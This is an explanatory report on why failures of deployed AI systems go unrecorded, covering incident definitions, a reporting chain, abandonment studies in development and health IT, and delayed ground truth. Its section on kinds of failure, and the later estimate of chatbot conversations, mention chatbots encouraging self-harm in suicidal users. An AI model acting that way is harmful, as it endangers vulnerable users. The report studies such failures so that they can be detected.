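# Why failures of deployed AI systems go unreported and how to surface them

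## What counts as a failure, and the steps by which one is recorded

Underreporting of AI failures is the gap between the failures that occur in deployed AI systems and those that are recorded. Deployed systems are those in real use rather than under test, and they range from a model that scores hospital patients for risk to a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. The developer, which builds the system, and the deployer, which puts it to use, are usually in a position to notice a fault. Sometimes one company is both.

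Systematic monitoring has made products and services safer in aviation, nuclear power, healthcare and the surveillance of medicines, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026). Mengesha, Owen and colleagues write in the paper that AI lacks both the institutions to collect reports consistently and the methods to interpret them. The AI Incident Database, a public collection to which anyone can submit a case, exists to help researchers and developers avoid repeating bad outcomes, but it can't help them learn from failures that leave no trace. Researchers who studied information systems in developing countries, and others who studied health IT, ran into the problem of untraceable failures decades earlier.

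### Kinds of failure

A deployed system fails when it does not perform as its developer, deployer or user intended, whether or not anyone is harmed. The clearest case is a breakdown. For example, a hospital's risk-scoring tool freezes and shows an error message instead of a score, and someone calls the IT desk within the hour.

A silent failure is a fault that causes no visible breakdown. Suppose the hospital's laboratory begins to send one blood value in a different unit. The tool still prints a score for every patient in the usual place and format, but the scores are wrong, and a check that the server is running will miss the problem. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues held seven focus groups with practitioners for *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), and they describe machine-learning systems in production as failing this way, through wrong decisions rather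 than crashes. A literature review, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), adds that a system can stay available and return technically valid answers while its accuracy, fairness or safety gets worse.

Degradation is a decline in performance over time. A common cause is drift, a change in the cases a model receives or in how those cases relate to the right answer. For example, a bank's fraud detector trained on last year's frauds catches fewer of this year's because thieves have changed their methods. Degradation usually gives no obvious sign, and even a team that measures performance regularly can miss it. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) cites a case in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of evaluation while the variety of the system's outputs shrank by a factor of 6.5. The case comes from Pandey's study of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks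 in several steps on their own. Pandey examined seven ways in which such systems fail in production and found no standard metric that detected more than two.

Misaligned behaviour is model behaviour that departs from what the developer or user intended, though the software runs normally. For example, a chatbot may reply promptly and fluently to a suicidal user but encourage self-harm.

These kinds overlap. The laboratory error could also show up as a decline in accuracy, and misaligned behaviour can be obvious or go unnoticed for months. The most important distinction for recording a failure is whether people can notice it without looking for it.

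### Why abandonment is a separate matter

Abandonment is a decision, announced or not, to stop building or using a system, and is not in itself a failure. A hospital that switches off a tool after finding that it misses sick patients has done the right thing, and a firm may drop a system that works well because the money has run out. Abandonment becomes a problem when an organisation drops a bad system without recording why, because the next buyer then has no warning.

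Mengesha and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country. No single applicant can afford to bring a claim, no journalist covers the story, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone formally naming the pattern. The harm from that model ends, but other lenders learn nothing from the failure.

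A useful account could reasonably answer the questions in *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a study of why organisations give up on AI systems. The study surveyed practitioners to find cases beyond those that count as incidents or are mature enough to reach the news. It asked at what stage the project stopped, which factors counted against it, who took part in the decision, and under what circumstances the organisation might reconsider. It also asked about projects that continued, including ones that should have stopped. Abandonment is therefore not a reliable sign of failure, because sound systems sometimes end early and bad ones sometimes stay in use.

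### What counts as an incident

Most public records of AI problems collect incidents rather than failures. An incident is an event in which an AI system contributes to harm. Some definitions also include near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not.

*The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), a talk by the AI Incident Database's director, recalled how the word "incident" was chosen in 2018. "Accidents", "failures" and "malfunctions" left out harms that people intend, while "vulnerabilities", "threats" and "hazards" did not describe events. "Incident" solved both problems, but incidents and failures do not always coincide. A criminal who steals money with voice-cloning software that works perfectly produces an incident without a technical failure. A fraud detector that has lost a third of its accuracy has failed, but there may be no incident to enter until somebody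 identifies a loss.

The AI Incident Database counts as an incident any "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that implicates an AI system. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) instructs editors to judge whether a system is implicated by asking if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. The harm need not be severe; an unjustified account suspension may qualify.

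The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, counts an event as an AI incident only if it causes actual harm. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of these harms: injury or damage to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of rights; or harm to property, communities or the environment. If such harm is plausible but has not happened, the paper uses the term "hazard" instead.

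The European Union's AI Act contains no definition of "incident" at all. The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the text for the narrower term "serious incident", which covers an incident or malfunction that leads directly or indirectly to one of four results:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
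- serious harm to property or the environment

*Article 3* on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows that lawmakers amended other parts of the article in 2026 but left this wording unchanged. The term determines what developers of high-risk systems must report. The EU has postponed these reporting rules to December 2027 at the earliest, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

The AI Incident Database, the OECD and the EU treat near misses differently. The database accepts a near miss only if something outside the system prevented the harm. An event counts if a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, so a safeguard that only just worked may leave no entry. The OECD classifies near misses as hazards, and its public monitor of news reports labels incidents and hazards separately, according to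 the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The EU's definition omits near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes them in its working definition but notes that no consensus existed as of July 2025.

Near misses can go unrecorded even when the definition of a failure includes them. Of 100 entries in the AI Incident Database with an older label that separates harm from near misses, 41 record harm, 15 record a near miss, and the rest are unclear. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out that mature high-risk industries routinely collect near misses as part of incident detection, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

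Small harms spread over many people are harder to classify. As written, the OECD's definition accommodates them best because it allows for a "series of events", and Perset and Aranda note that smaller incidents can accumulate into a serious one. The AI Incident Database requires an event with identifiable boundaries. Its editors normally exclude aggregate claims that they cannot break down into such events, and they class a study that reports only a pattern as an "issue", the database's term for a harm that has yet to occur or be detected. Scale can help a case qualify under the EU's rules. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) limits reportable rights infringements to those that interfere significantly with protected rights on a large scale, and gives the example of a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods. A single wrongly refused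 loan would probably not qualify, although the same draft uses one to illustrate indirect causation.

Even with an agreed definition, it would still be unclear how to count incidents. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether harm from one model to many people is one incident or many, and the choice can change a total enormously. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that in 2025 chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in about 4 million conversations with users in the United States. After removing duplicates and general articles, they found three individual cases for that year in the OECD's monitor. Their estimate is rough because it extends OpenAI's published figures to all chatbots. The two numbers also measure different things, since the monitor's cases involve a known suicide, murder-suicide or act of self-harm, whereas the estimate counts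 replies regardless of what followed.

Degraded performance with no known victim mostly falls outside all three definitions of an incident. Atherton and McGregor advise editors to exclude wrong answers that nobody relied on, and to exclude degraded performance and routine downtime unless there is evidence of meaningful effects. The Commission's draft lists "significant drops in accuracy" as an example of an incident or malfunction, but a drop becomes a serious incident only if it leads to one of the four results. European medical device law defines an incident more broadly. According to the draft, that definition includes "deterioration in the characteristics or performance of a device", with no requirement that a patient has been harmed.

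None of them covers disuse. If nurses stop opening a tool because they no longer trust its scores, it harms nobody from then on, and there is no event to record. The AI Act has separate terms for recalling a system and withdrawing it from the market, but neither seems to cover staff quietly ignoring a tool. Their reason for ignoring it may still be the best evidence that it failed.

### The reporting chain

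A failure must pass through four steps, called the reporting chain, before it can appear in a public record. Detection means a person or monitoring program finds a problem. Attribution means someone traces the problem to the AI system rather than to another cause, such as the patient's illness or a colleague's mistake. Reporting means someone who knows passes the information to a regulator, a journalist, a database or the public. Capture means the keeper of a public record finds and accepts the report.

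The four-step chain closely follows a sequence in the appendix to Mengesha and colleagues' framework, which they describe as a funnel with six filters: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure and reporting, capture, and scope. The four-step version treats recording (a record of the harm is created and survives) as part of reporting, and scope (the report fits the database's definition) as part of capture. The definitions compared above therefore filter reports at the end of the chain, after most failures may already have dropped out.

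To illustrate how the steps combine, suppose an AI system makes 1,000 harmful errors. The percentages below are invented, and each applies only to the errors that passed the previous step.

| Step | Share that passes (invented) | Errors remaining | Errors lost at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 40% | 400 | 600 |
| Attribution | 30% | 120 | 280 |
| Reporting | 25% | 30 | 90 |
| Capture | 20% | 6 | 24 |

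The calculation is 1,000 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.25 × 0.20 = 6. Only 0.6% of the errors reach the public record, even though no single rate is close to zero. People in the organisations involved know about 120 of the errors and know that the AI caused them, which is twenty times the number on the public record.

Because the rates multiply, doubling any one of them only doubles the number of recorded errors. Raising detection to 80% gives 12 recorded errors, and so does raising capture to 40%. Doubling all four rates would give 96, still fewer than one in ten. With the other rates unchanged, perfect capture would raise the total to 30, but perfect detection would raise it only to 15, because the later steps would lose most of the extra errors detected. The column of losses can therefore mislead, since it shows by far the most errors lost at detection.

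The same multiplication distorts comparisons between kinds of harm. If there were 1,000 fatal crashes of driverless cars and 90% passed each step, again an invented figure, the record would hold 656 of them. A reader who compared 656 with 6 would conclude that crashes were about a hundred times as common as the other errors, when the true numbers were equal. Mengesha and colleagues write that the biases at successive stages "compound multiplicatively", favouring sudden, dramatic harms over slow, diffuse ones. Changes over time are just as ambiguous. A rise from 6 to 12 recorded errors could mean that twice as many occurred, or that the same number occurred and press interest doubled.

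In practice, a change in one rate is also likely to change others. A better monitor may find subtler errors, which are harder to trace to the AI, so attribution falls as detection rises. Reporting can also raise detection, since one well-publicised report may prompt other deployers to check their own systems and find the same fault.

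## Unrecorded abandonment in development projects and health IT

Two older fields, ICT for development and health IT, ran into untraceable failures. ICT for development deals with information and communication technology in poorer countries. Health IT ranges from electronic records to alarms that patients wear at home.

### Heeks's three kinds of failure

Most information systems projects in developing countries fail totally or partially, according to Richard Heeks's *Failure, Success and Improvisation of Information Systems Projects in Developing Countries* (2002). Heeks divided the failures into three kinds. In a total failure, the organisation never gets the system running or abandons it immediately. In a partial failure, the system goes into use but misses major goals or has serious unwanted effects. In a sustainability failure, the system succeeds at first, but the organisation abandons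 it after a year or so.

Heeks's example of a sustainability failure is a set of touch-screen kiosks for rural communities in South Africa. Residents liked the kiosks at first, but they offered little local or up-to-date content. People stopped using them, and the project removed them within a year. An evaluator who visited in the first few months could honestly have reported a success.

Heeks treats abandonment as failure, even if dropping the system was the right decision, because the people who started the project did not get what they wanted.

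Heeks wrote that nobody knew what share of projects fell into each group. He explained that academics and others who wanted to evaluate projects lacked the resources, while aid donors and others who had the resources did not want to. A donor that has announced a successful launch has little to gain from paying for a return visit. Without that visit, a failure can go undetected, and detection is the first step of the reporting chain.

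Heeks nevertheless published an estimate a year later, based on survey data, that 35% of e-government projects in developing countries were total failures, 50% were partial failures and 15% were full successes. Masiero repeats these figures in *The Origins of Failure*, but warns that they depend on their time and place and notes the lack of more recent data. The figures cover only projects that somebody knew about and was willing to classify. The true rate of total and partial failure combined was above 85% if projects that vanished without trace failed more often than the rest, but below it if people with bad experiences were more likely to answer the survey.

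### The design-actuality gap

Heeks attributed failure to a mismatch between the conditions a system's design assumes and the conditions where people use it. He called this the design-actuality gap, though many writers, including Heeks, also say "design-reality gap". The larger the gap, the greater the risk of failure. An analyst looks for gaps along seven dimensions: information, technology, work processes, people's goals and values, staffing and skills, management, and other resources such as time and money.

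Suppose a foreign company builds a chatbot that answers patients' health questions for a public clinic. The clinic is imaginary and the ratings are only a judgement, but several of the problems come from real pilots. *4 Lessons Learned From Global Digital Health AI Chatbot Failures* (Vota, 2025) summarises a Frontier Technologies Hub report on four health chatbots in Peru, Kenya and Nigeria.

| Dimension | What the design assumes | What happens at the clinic | Gap |
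|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Patients can use long answers in medical English | Many patients cannot read English and need short, plain replies | High |
| Technology | Patients have phones and mobile data | They have both | Low |
| Processes | A nurse takes over when a question needs expert care | The clinic has given no nurse this job | High |
| Objectives and values | Patients mainly want fast answers | Patients care more about confidentiality | Medium |
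| Staffing and skills | Patients and nurses can use the software unaided | Some patients need a relative's help, and nurses need training | High |
| Management systems and structures | The clinic can approve the tool itself | The health authority wants proof that a pilot cannot yet supply | High |
| Other resources | Someone will pay for the service | The grant ends after a year and the clinic has no budget for it | High |

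The only low rating is for technology. Checking that the chatbot is online or testing its medical knowledge in English would reveal no problem. The clinic could stop using it after a year, and the developer's tests would still show that it works.

Heeks described three situations in which large gaps are especially likely. A "hard-soft" gap arises when designers follow technical logic and ignore people, politics and culture. A private-public gap arises when a government body adopts a system designed for business. A country-context gap arises when a system designed for a rich country is used in a poor one. The imaginary chatbot has all three gaps to some degree.

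Local staff can narrow a gap by changing the design or the way they work, which Heeks called improvisation. The Kenyan chatbot team did this early, choosing a structured decision tree over generative AI after young adults in focus groups said they wanted a private and trustworthy source of information on sexual health.

The model is easier to apply after a failure than before one, because an analyst who knows that a project failed can nearly always find a gap to blame. Two analysts might also rate the same clinic differently. The teaching questions published with Heeks's paper include whether the seven dimensions are "necessary and sufficient" and whose version of reality they measure. A deployer can use the dimensions to decide where to look for trouble, but not to count projects that have already disappeared.

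### Systems that work as designed and still fail

Masiero objects that the model doesn't adequately cover well-implemented systems that fit their users' view of reality and still disappoint. She draws on Lyytinen and Hirschheim's older classification of failures. A system may not meet its specification (correspondence failure), developers may fail to put it into practice (process failure), or the intended users may not use it (interaction failure). In an expectation failure, developers finish the system and people use it, but it does not do what one or more important groups expected.

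Masiero studied the Ration Card Management System in the Indian state of Kerala. The system was part of the computerisation of a public programme that sells subsidised rice, wheat, sugar and kerosene to poor households. Between November 2011 and September 2012, she interviewed 126 people, including officials, designers and beneficiaries, and observed the system in use in government offices and ration shops. Many people used the system, but the project missed its objectives because the design did not match the programme's core purpose.

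She presents her argument as an extension of Heeks's model, whose seven dimensions, in her view, show where a gap lies but not why designers created it. She adds a way to trace the chain of causes behind each gap. She also argues that expectation failures have become more important since Heeks wrote, because people in developing countries now use more technology and take a larger part in designing it. This is plausible, but she supports it with general trends and one detailed case rather than a count of failures by type.

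Anyone who relies on abandonment to identify bad systems is especially likely to miss expectation failures. The Kerala system was running and had users, so a survey of abandoned projects would have left it out, and a report on usage would have listed it as a success. Masiero found the failure by comparing the system's results with the reasons for building it.

### The NASSS framework

Official adoption figures can hide how little a system is used. In Norway, 75% of hospitals had adopted telehealth in principle, but a national audit found that fewer than 1% of outpatient consultations in the participating specialties took place by telehealth in 2013. *Beyond Adoption* (Greenhalgh, Wherton and colleagues, 2017) cites the audit as background to NASSS, a framework for predicting and explaining the non-adoption, abandonment, scale-up, spread and sustainability of health technologies.

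The framework has seven domains:

- **The condition:** how well doctors understand the illness, how predictable it is, and what other illnesses and social circumstances affect the patient
- **The technology:** how dependable it is, what kind of knowledge it produces, what training it needs, and how easily the organisation could replace the supplier
- **The value proposition:** whether the developer has a business case and whether patients benefit at a reasonable cost
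- **The adopters:** what staff, patients and relatives must do differently
- **The organisation:** whether it has the money, leadership and willingness to change its routines
- **The wider context:** regulation, politics, funding rules and the attitude of professional bodies
- **Adaptation over time:** whether people can adjust the technology and the service as circumstances change

An analyst rates each domain as simple, complicated or complex. Complicated problems have many interacting parts, and complex ones are also unpredictable and hard to break down. For staff, a technology is simple if nobody's role changes, complicated if people must learn new skills, and complex if it threatens their professional identity or their jobs.

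Greenhalgh and colleagues reviewed the literature and studied six technology programmes in the United Kingdom. They followed the programmes for up to three years across more than 20 organisations, and collected over 400 hours of observation, 165 interviews and 200 documents. Programmes with complicated problems were difficult but not impossible to carry out, but those that were complex in several domains rarely, if ever, became part of ordinary care.

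Their cases include several abandonments that a short evaluation might have missed. One social care organisation considered 11 people with cognitive impairment eligible for GPS trackers. Seven agreed to try them, and three were still using them at the end of the 18-month study. A hospital clinic for pregnant women with diabetes gave up video consultations, while two other services at the same hospital trust were holding about 20% of their follow-up appointments by video. Fewer than five families actively used a web portal for organising a relative's care, but more than 1,000 used an app that a charity had built for the same purpose. The charity had planned to run a helpdesk and actively recruit users, whereas the portal's developer did not at first expect anyone to need training or support.

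The programme closest to today's AI tools used predictive risk scores to find older people likely to need emergency hospital admission. The data system behind the scores was officially part of normal business, and a manager who counted installations would have recorded full adoption. But staff combined the scores with their own judgement and sometimes bypassed the system when they shared care plans.

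All six programmes were British, and Greenhalgh and colleagues developed the framework partly from these cases, so the cases cannot independently test it. They call for further testing and intend the domains as a guide to discussion rather than a checklist. Their evidence that abandonment is poorly documented extends beyond these cases. A 2004 review by Greenhalgh's team found few studies of how people give up on innovations or whether large programmes last, and a 2010 update found little new evidence on whether programmes spread and last. Researchers were able to record the details of the GPS and video cases because they stayed for years, which most deployers cannot afford.

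### Evaluations that stay unpublished

Even when someone evaluates a system, other organisations learn nothing from the evaluation unless its results are published. *Publication and related biases in health services research* (Ayorinde, Williams and colleagues, 2020) screened 6,155 references for evidence that researchers publish favourable results more readily than unfavourable ones. It found only four studies designed to investigate the question, three of them about health IT.

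One was a 2007 survey by Elske Ammenwerth, which asked people who evaluate health IT what they had studied in the previous three years and whether they had published the results. About half of the studies had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, conference proceedings or books. Some of the others existed only as internal reports, theses or papers at local meetings, and about a third were unpublished. Respondents gave these reasons:

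- the results would not interest others
- a publication was still in preparation
- they had no time to write
- the study was of limited scientific quality
- there were political or legal obstacles
- the study was for internal use only

Of these reasons, only political or legal obstacles and internal use clearly concern what an organisation might want to hide. Legal obstacles can include contract terms that forbid customers to discuss a product's faults. Lack of time is a more ordinary reason, and it could leave good results unreported as easily as bad ones.

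The response rate was 18.8%, based on the 136 replies from 722 people in the review's table, although the review's text gives 118 replies. With so few replies, the people who answered may not represent everyone who was asked. Ammenwerth recruited partly from people who had published evaluations as first author, and they are probably more likely than average to get their work published. The real share of unpublished studies may therefore have been higher than a third. However, people with a grievance about an unpublished study could also have been more likely to answer, which would have made the survey's estimate too high.

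A more direct method is to list studies before their results are known and then check whether they are published. Vawdrey did this in 2013 with 62 completed trials of electronic health records in ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register in the United States. Investigators had published 47 of them. Ayorinde and colleagues regrouped his data by result and found that investigators had published 35 of 38 trials with positive results (92%) and 12 of 16 with neutral or negative results (75%). With so few trials, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.177).

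Vawdrey could not learn the results of eight unpublished trials, so the gap in publication rates between positive trials and others is uncertain. If all eight were neutral or negative, the publication rate for such trials would fall to 12 of 24, or 50%, against 92% for positive ones. If all eight were positive, the rates would be nearly equal, at 76% for positive trials and 75% for the others.

The third health IT study, by Machan in 2006, found positive results in 69.8% of 86 published evaluations and negative results in 14%. This imbalance suggests bias, but nobody knows what the proportions would be if every evaluation were published. Ayorinde and colleagues called the evidence from all these studies "very weak" and concluded that publication bias may exist in the field but its size is hard to estimate.

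Later research used larger samples but did not settle the matter. In *Nonpublication Rates and Characteristics of Registered Randomized Clinical Trials in Digital Health* (2018), Al-Durra, Nolan and colleagues followed 556 trials that ended between April 2010 and April 2013. About five years later, 150 (27%) had no published report of a main outcome. The rate was lower than in other fields, where several studies found about half of trials unpublished. Industry-funded trials went unpublished about 1.5 times as often as others, but only 38 trials had industry funding and the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers excluded trials that dealt only with electronic records or hospital information systems. They also did not test whether unfavourable results were less likely to be published, so the 27% does not measure publication bias.

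Even fewer of the 556 trials, 61 (11%), had posted results on the register itself. *Characteristics of Neuropsychiatric Mobile Health Trials* (2020) also found that few of the trials it examined had done so.

Registered trials are probably the best-documented part of health IT. Registration creates a public entry, so others can notice if the results never appear. A hospital that tries a tool for six months and lets the licence lapse leaves nothing to follow up. Even published evaluations are hard to keep track of. Ammenwerth and a colleague built an online inventory of health IT evaluations, the *Evaluation Database*, but according to its website, nobody is maintaining it now because of a lack of funding.

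### Mobile-health pilots and Uganda's moratorium

Between about 2005 and 2010, aid agencies, charities and companies started many small projects that used mobile phones for health care. According to *Establishing Standards to Evaluate the Impact of Integrating Digital Health* (2018), many aimed only to show that an idea could work and gave little thought to what a national service would need. People in the field coined the word "pilotitis" for the result. *Beyond pilotitis* (Huang, Blaschke and Lucas, 2017) notes that many of the tools won over substantial numbers of patients and health workers, but generally failed to gain the place in national health systems that would have kept them going.

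Uganda became the standard example because a map showed how many pilots were running there in 2010. *An Exploratory Study on the Evaluation of eHealth Interventions in Uganda* (Nabukenya and Ashaba, 2020) reports that of 36 mobile-health initiatives in the country in 2008 and 2009, about 23 never moved beyond the pilot phase. The health ministry's own *National eHealth Strategy* describes a "fragmented landscape of ICT pilot projects" and warns of duplicated work and wasted money.

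In January 2012 the ministry imposed a moratorium on new eHealth projects until it could write a comprehensive policy. Its notice, ADM 45/273/01, exempted projects that obtained administrative approval. Zere, who wrote about the notice for a Ugandan health-rights group, attributes the moratorium to legal problems, including data protection. *A mixed methods approach to prioritizing components of Uganda's eHealth environment* describes a broader purpose of strengthening the government's oversight so that public and donor money would benefit as many people as possible.

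A month later, David McCann, a technology specialist at UNICEF Uganda, wrote in *A Ugandan mHealth Moratorium Is a Good Thing* (McCann, 2012) that organisations were handing out different phones and tablets for similar purposes. He added that a project tracking drug shortages in one district usually could not share data with a similar project in another. He wanted every pilot to send its data to a central system, so that the information would survive "the entire small-scale NGO graveyard of projects". UNICEF was itself a leading promoter of digital health projects in Uganda, so McCann was not a neutral observer.

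Commenters on McCann's article disagreed about central control. One described a remote district in another East African country that had to replace a regional system it used effectively with an unfinished national one that local staff did not trust. Another recalled promising programmes in Tanzania that stopped after the test phase because donors would not pay for proprietary software and nobody else would buy it. A working tool can disappear because of a purchasing rule, or because a ministry prefers a worse one. A list of abandoned systems that omits the reasons would group these cases with tools that harmed patients.

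The moratorium gave the ministry a way to learn about new projects. Zere describes the notice as concerning approval and mentions no duty to report how a project ended. The moratorium may not have stopped pilots from proliferating. ICTworks, a website about technology in development, later noted that the government had announced a moratorium on digital health pilots more than once.

Evaluation was still limited years later. Between June and November 2018, Nabukenya and Ashaba interviewed 22 people at 18 institutions that run or fund eHealth in Uganda. Half said that their organisations put great effort into evaluation, 18% reported some effort, 23% very little and 9% none. The most common reason for evaluating a system, given by 32%, was to check that it worked. One participant said that internal evaluations also "contribute to our marketing strategy for the systems". Nabukenya and Ashaba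 concluded that organisations monitored whether systems worked and whether people adopted them, but seldom measured their effect on health. An organisation can therefore truthfully say that it evaluates its systems but have no way to detect the expectation failures that Masiero described.

Some governments have documented a failure properly. Nabukenya and Ashaba cite the United Kingdom's national electronic health records programme. Evaluators found that it had limited visible benefits for doctors and patients, and their findings guided the decision to close it. The programme was large and publicly funded, and evaluators were already studying it when it ran into trouble. A small pilot with a one-year grant seldom has any of these advantages.

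### AI tools in community health programmes

AI tools are now entering the same kind of programme. Community health workers provide basic care outside hospitals, often in villages, and many work for non-governmental organisations (NGOs). *Governance, scale, and integration* (O'Donovan, Ballard and colleagues, 2026) discusses a survey of 28 NGOs that run community health programmes in 18 countries. According to co-author Nathan Miller's summary, 61% were piloting AI tools, but only one NGO reported meaningful integration with a national health system. While 57% rated their own AI capacity as solid, nearly two-thirds judged the health systems around them barely ready or not ready at all.

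Miller adds that tools tend to produce poor results where clinics, staff or referral routes are missing. These results often go undetected, he says, because organisations count the launch of a pilot as success and do not check whether patients' health improved. This is similar to Heeks's account of donors who lack the will to evaluate. Miller's explanation is an interpretation by people who work in the field, not a survey finding, because NGOs cannot report results they did not detect.

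Miller has also mapped individual programmes. In December 2025 he used AI search tools to find 38. The 2026 update, *Updated mapping of AI in CHW programs*, covers 44, of which 23 use large language models, usually in a chatbot that answers health workers' questions. About 18 (41%) are at the pilot stage or earlier. Eleven claim national scale, but several operate in one district or have only a funded plan to expand.

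Only a handful of the programmes have had a rigorous evaluation, and the results are mixed:

- In Nigeria, a World Bank trial of a language-model assistant at a group of clinics found no significant improvement in care.
- In Rwanda, the health organisation PATH ran a trial in which health workers, using their own judgement, made the correct referral decision in 97.9% of cases. No language model beat that figure, though the best one nearly matched it.
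- In Guatemala, a tool that reads blood-pressure monitors and ultrasound helped to detect more cases of dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy, in a small feasibility trial.
- ThinkMD, a decision-support tool, improved health workers' adherence to treatment guidelines in a study without full randomisation.

The Rwandan result shows that a tool can be accurate and still offer little. A developer who tested only the model's accuracy would have missed the problem, which PATH found because it also measured the health workers. Miller notes that the language models in the two disappointing trials are already obsolete. Newer models might do better, but showing that would require a new trial, and the models might have changed again by the time it finished.

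Fewer than half of the 44 programmes have any peer-reviewed publication, and most of those publications test accuracy rather than the effect on care. About half of the programmes are documented in an organisation's own reports or on a website. A few appear only in a press release or a social media post, and Miller found it hard to confirm that they were still running. These few may be the clearest current examples of possible unrecorded abandonment, because an outsider cannot tell whether a programme that went quiet after announcing its launch is doing well, struggling or closed.

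The mapping probably understates the number of abandoned programmes. A search of public sources cannot find a pilot that never had a web page, and it will often miss one whose page has disappeared. The programmes are concentrated in India, Kenya and Rwanda and in maternal and child health, so the results may not apply to other regions or kinds of care.

### The missing count of abandoned systems

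Researchers using different methods agree that failure is common and that few organisations measure results. Heeks used surveys and case studies, Greenhalgh and colleagues watched staff at work, and Nabukenya and Ashaba interviewed the people who run the systems. Their agreement is stronger evidence than any single percentage. But the evidence comes mostly from health care and government, and often from projects that outsiders paid for. A bank that loses money when its fraud detector fails has more reason to check results than a charity whose grant ends at launch.

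None of this research provides a reliable rate of unrecorded abandonment. Calculating one requires knowing how many systems organisations abandoned in a given period and how many of those have a public explanation. If organisations abandoned 200 systems and publicly explained 30 of those decisions, 85% would be unrecorded. Someone who searched only public sources would find the 30 but could not learn about the other 170. Studies of abandoned AI systems that start from public cases have the same limitation.

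None of the available percentages measures how often projects are abandoned without a record. Heeks's 35% combines systems that organisations abandoned with systems that never worked, and does not separate recorded cases from unrecorded ones. Ammenwerth's unpublished third is a share of evaluations, and the systems evaluated may still be in use. The Ugandan figure of 23 out of 36 comes closest, because it is based on a list of projects and how far each one got. But a pilot that does not expand may have served its purpose and ended as planned, and the figure does not show how many of the 23 left a public account.

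An approval rule like Uganda's could supply the missing count of abandoned projects. The ministry would have to keep a list of every project it approved, check a few years later whether each one was still running, and publish the results along with the reasons any had stopped.

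## Why a failing AI system can look healthy

A failure cannot be reported until somebody detects it, which usually requires ground truth, the correct answer learned independently of the system. For example, a bank may learn that its fraud detector missed a theft only when a customer complains. Ground truth alone is not enough, because a system can harm people while its measured accuracy stays high, and a drop in accuracy does not necessarily mean that it has stopped helping them.

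### Answers that arrive late or never

Lenders wait months to learn whether a borrower will default. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) calls such a wait the "blind period". Banks can take six months or more to confirm a suspected fault, partly because of their own checks on new software. In six months, a lender that approves 100 loans a day would make about 18,000 loans with a faulty model.

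*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested how a delay in getting ground truth affects an alarm for falling performance. In the simulation, a model's precision, the share of its positive predictions that are correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. The alarm was set to sound when precision dropped by more than 5%. It sounded several steps late when ground truth was delayed by a week, and never sounded when the delay was a month. The simulation covered little more than a month, so the alarm might have sounded eventually in a longer one.

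Some companies pay people to label cases by hand so that they learn sooner whether the system was right. Engineers interviewed for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) described unpredictable delays in getting labels, and one said that their organisation hired freelancers to label about 20 cases a day. If a system handled 10,000 cases a day and got 5% of them wrong, it would make 500 errors a day, and the freelancers would see about one of them.

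In other cases, the correct answer is never recorded. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a standard definition counts a patient as having it only if clinicians ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that this leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody treated. If a prediction model also misses such a patient, the evaluation counts its low score as correct.

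### Answers only for the cases a system selects

A lender sees repayment only from the loan applicants it accepts. Suppose its model accepts 600 of 1,000 applicants. The lender can't see whether the other 400 would have repaid.

| Model's decision | Would repay | Would default | Does the lender learn the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept (600) | 570 | 30 | Yes |
| Reject (400) | 300 | 100 | No |

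The lender sees that 570 of the model's 600 approvals were good decisions and concludes that the model is right 95% of the time. The model's true accuracy across all 1,000 applicants is 67%, because 100 of the 400 it rejected would have defaulted and the other 300 would have repaid. If the model began to reject more good applicants, the lender's figures might not change.

Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, report that testing a credit model only on previously accepted borrowers overstates its performance. They could check this because their data, unusually, included loans that a lender had approved at random. Their results suggest that a lender could raise its profit by about 8% by accounting for rejected applicants when it decides how many people to accept.

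Waiting longer does not remove this kind of error. According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), measured accuracy is biased if the model's decision or the right answer affects which answers arrive, and only out of date if the delay is unrelated to both. An employer that uses a hiring tool has the same problem as the lender, since it never sees how rejected candidates would have done the job.

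### Changes in inputs and changes in the right answer

Staff can see some kinds of drift without ground truth, depending on what has changed. Statisticians write P(X) for the distribution of inputs, P(Y|X) for the probability of an answer given an input, and P(Y) for the overall frequency of each answer. The table follows Solozobov's classification and uses a lender as the example.

| Type of drift | What changes | Example | Visible without ground truth? |
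|---|---|---|---|
| Input (covariate) drift | P(X) | The lender advertises to students, and younger people apply | Yes |
| Concept drift | P(Y\|X) | A recession makes people with the same income and credit history more likely to default | No, if the inputs stay the same |
| Prior probability shift | P(Y) | Defaults rise from 2% to 4% of loans | Partly |

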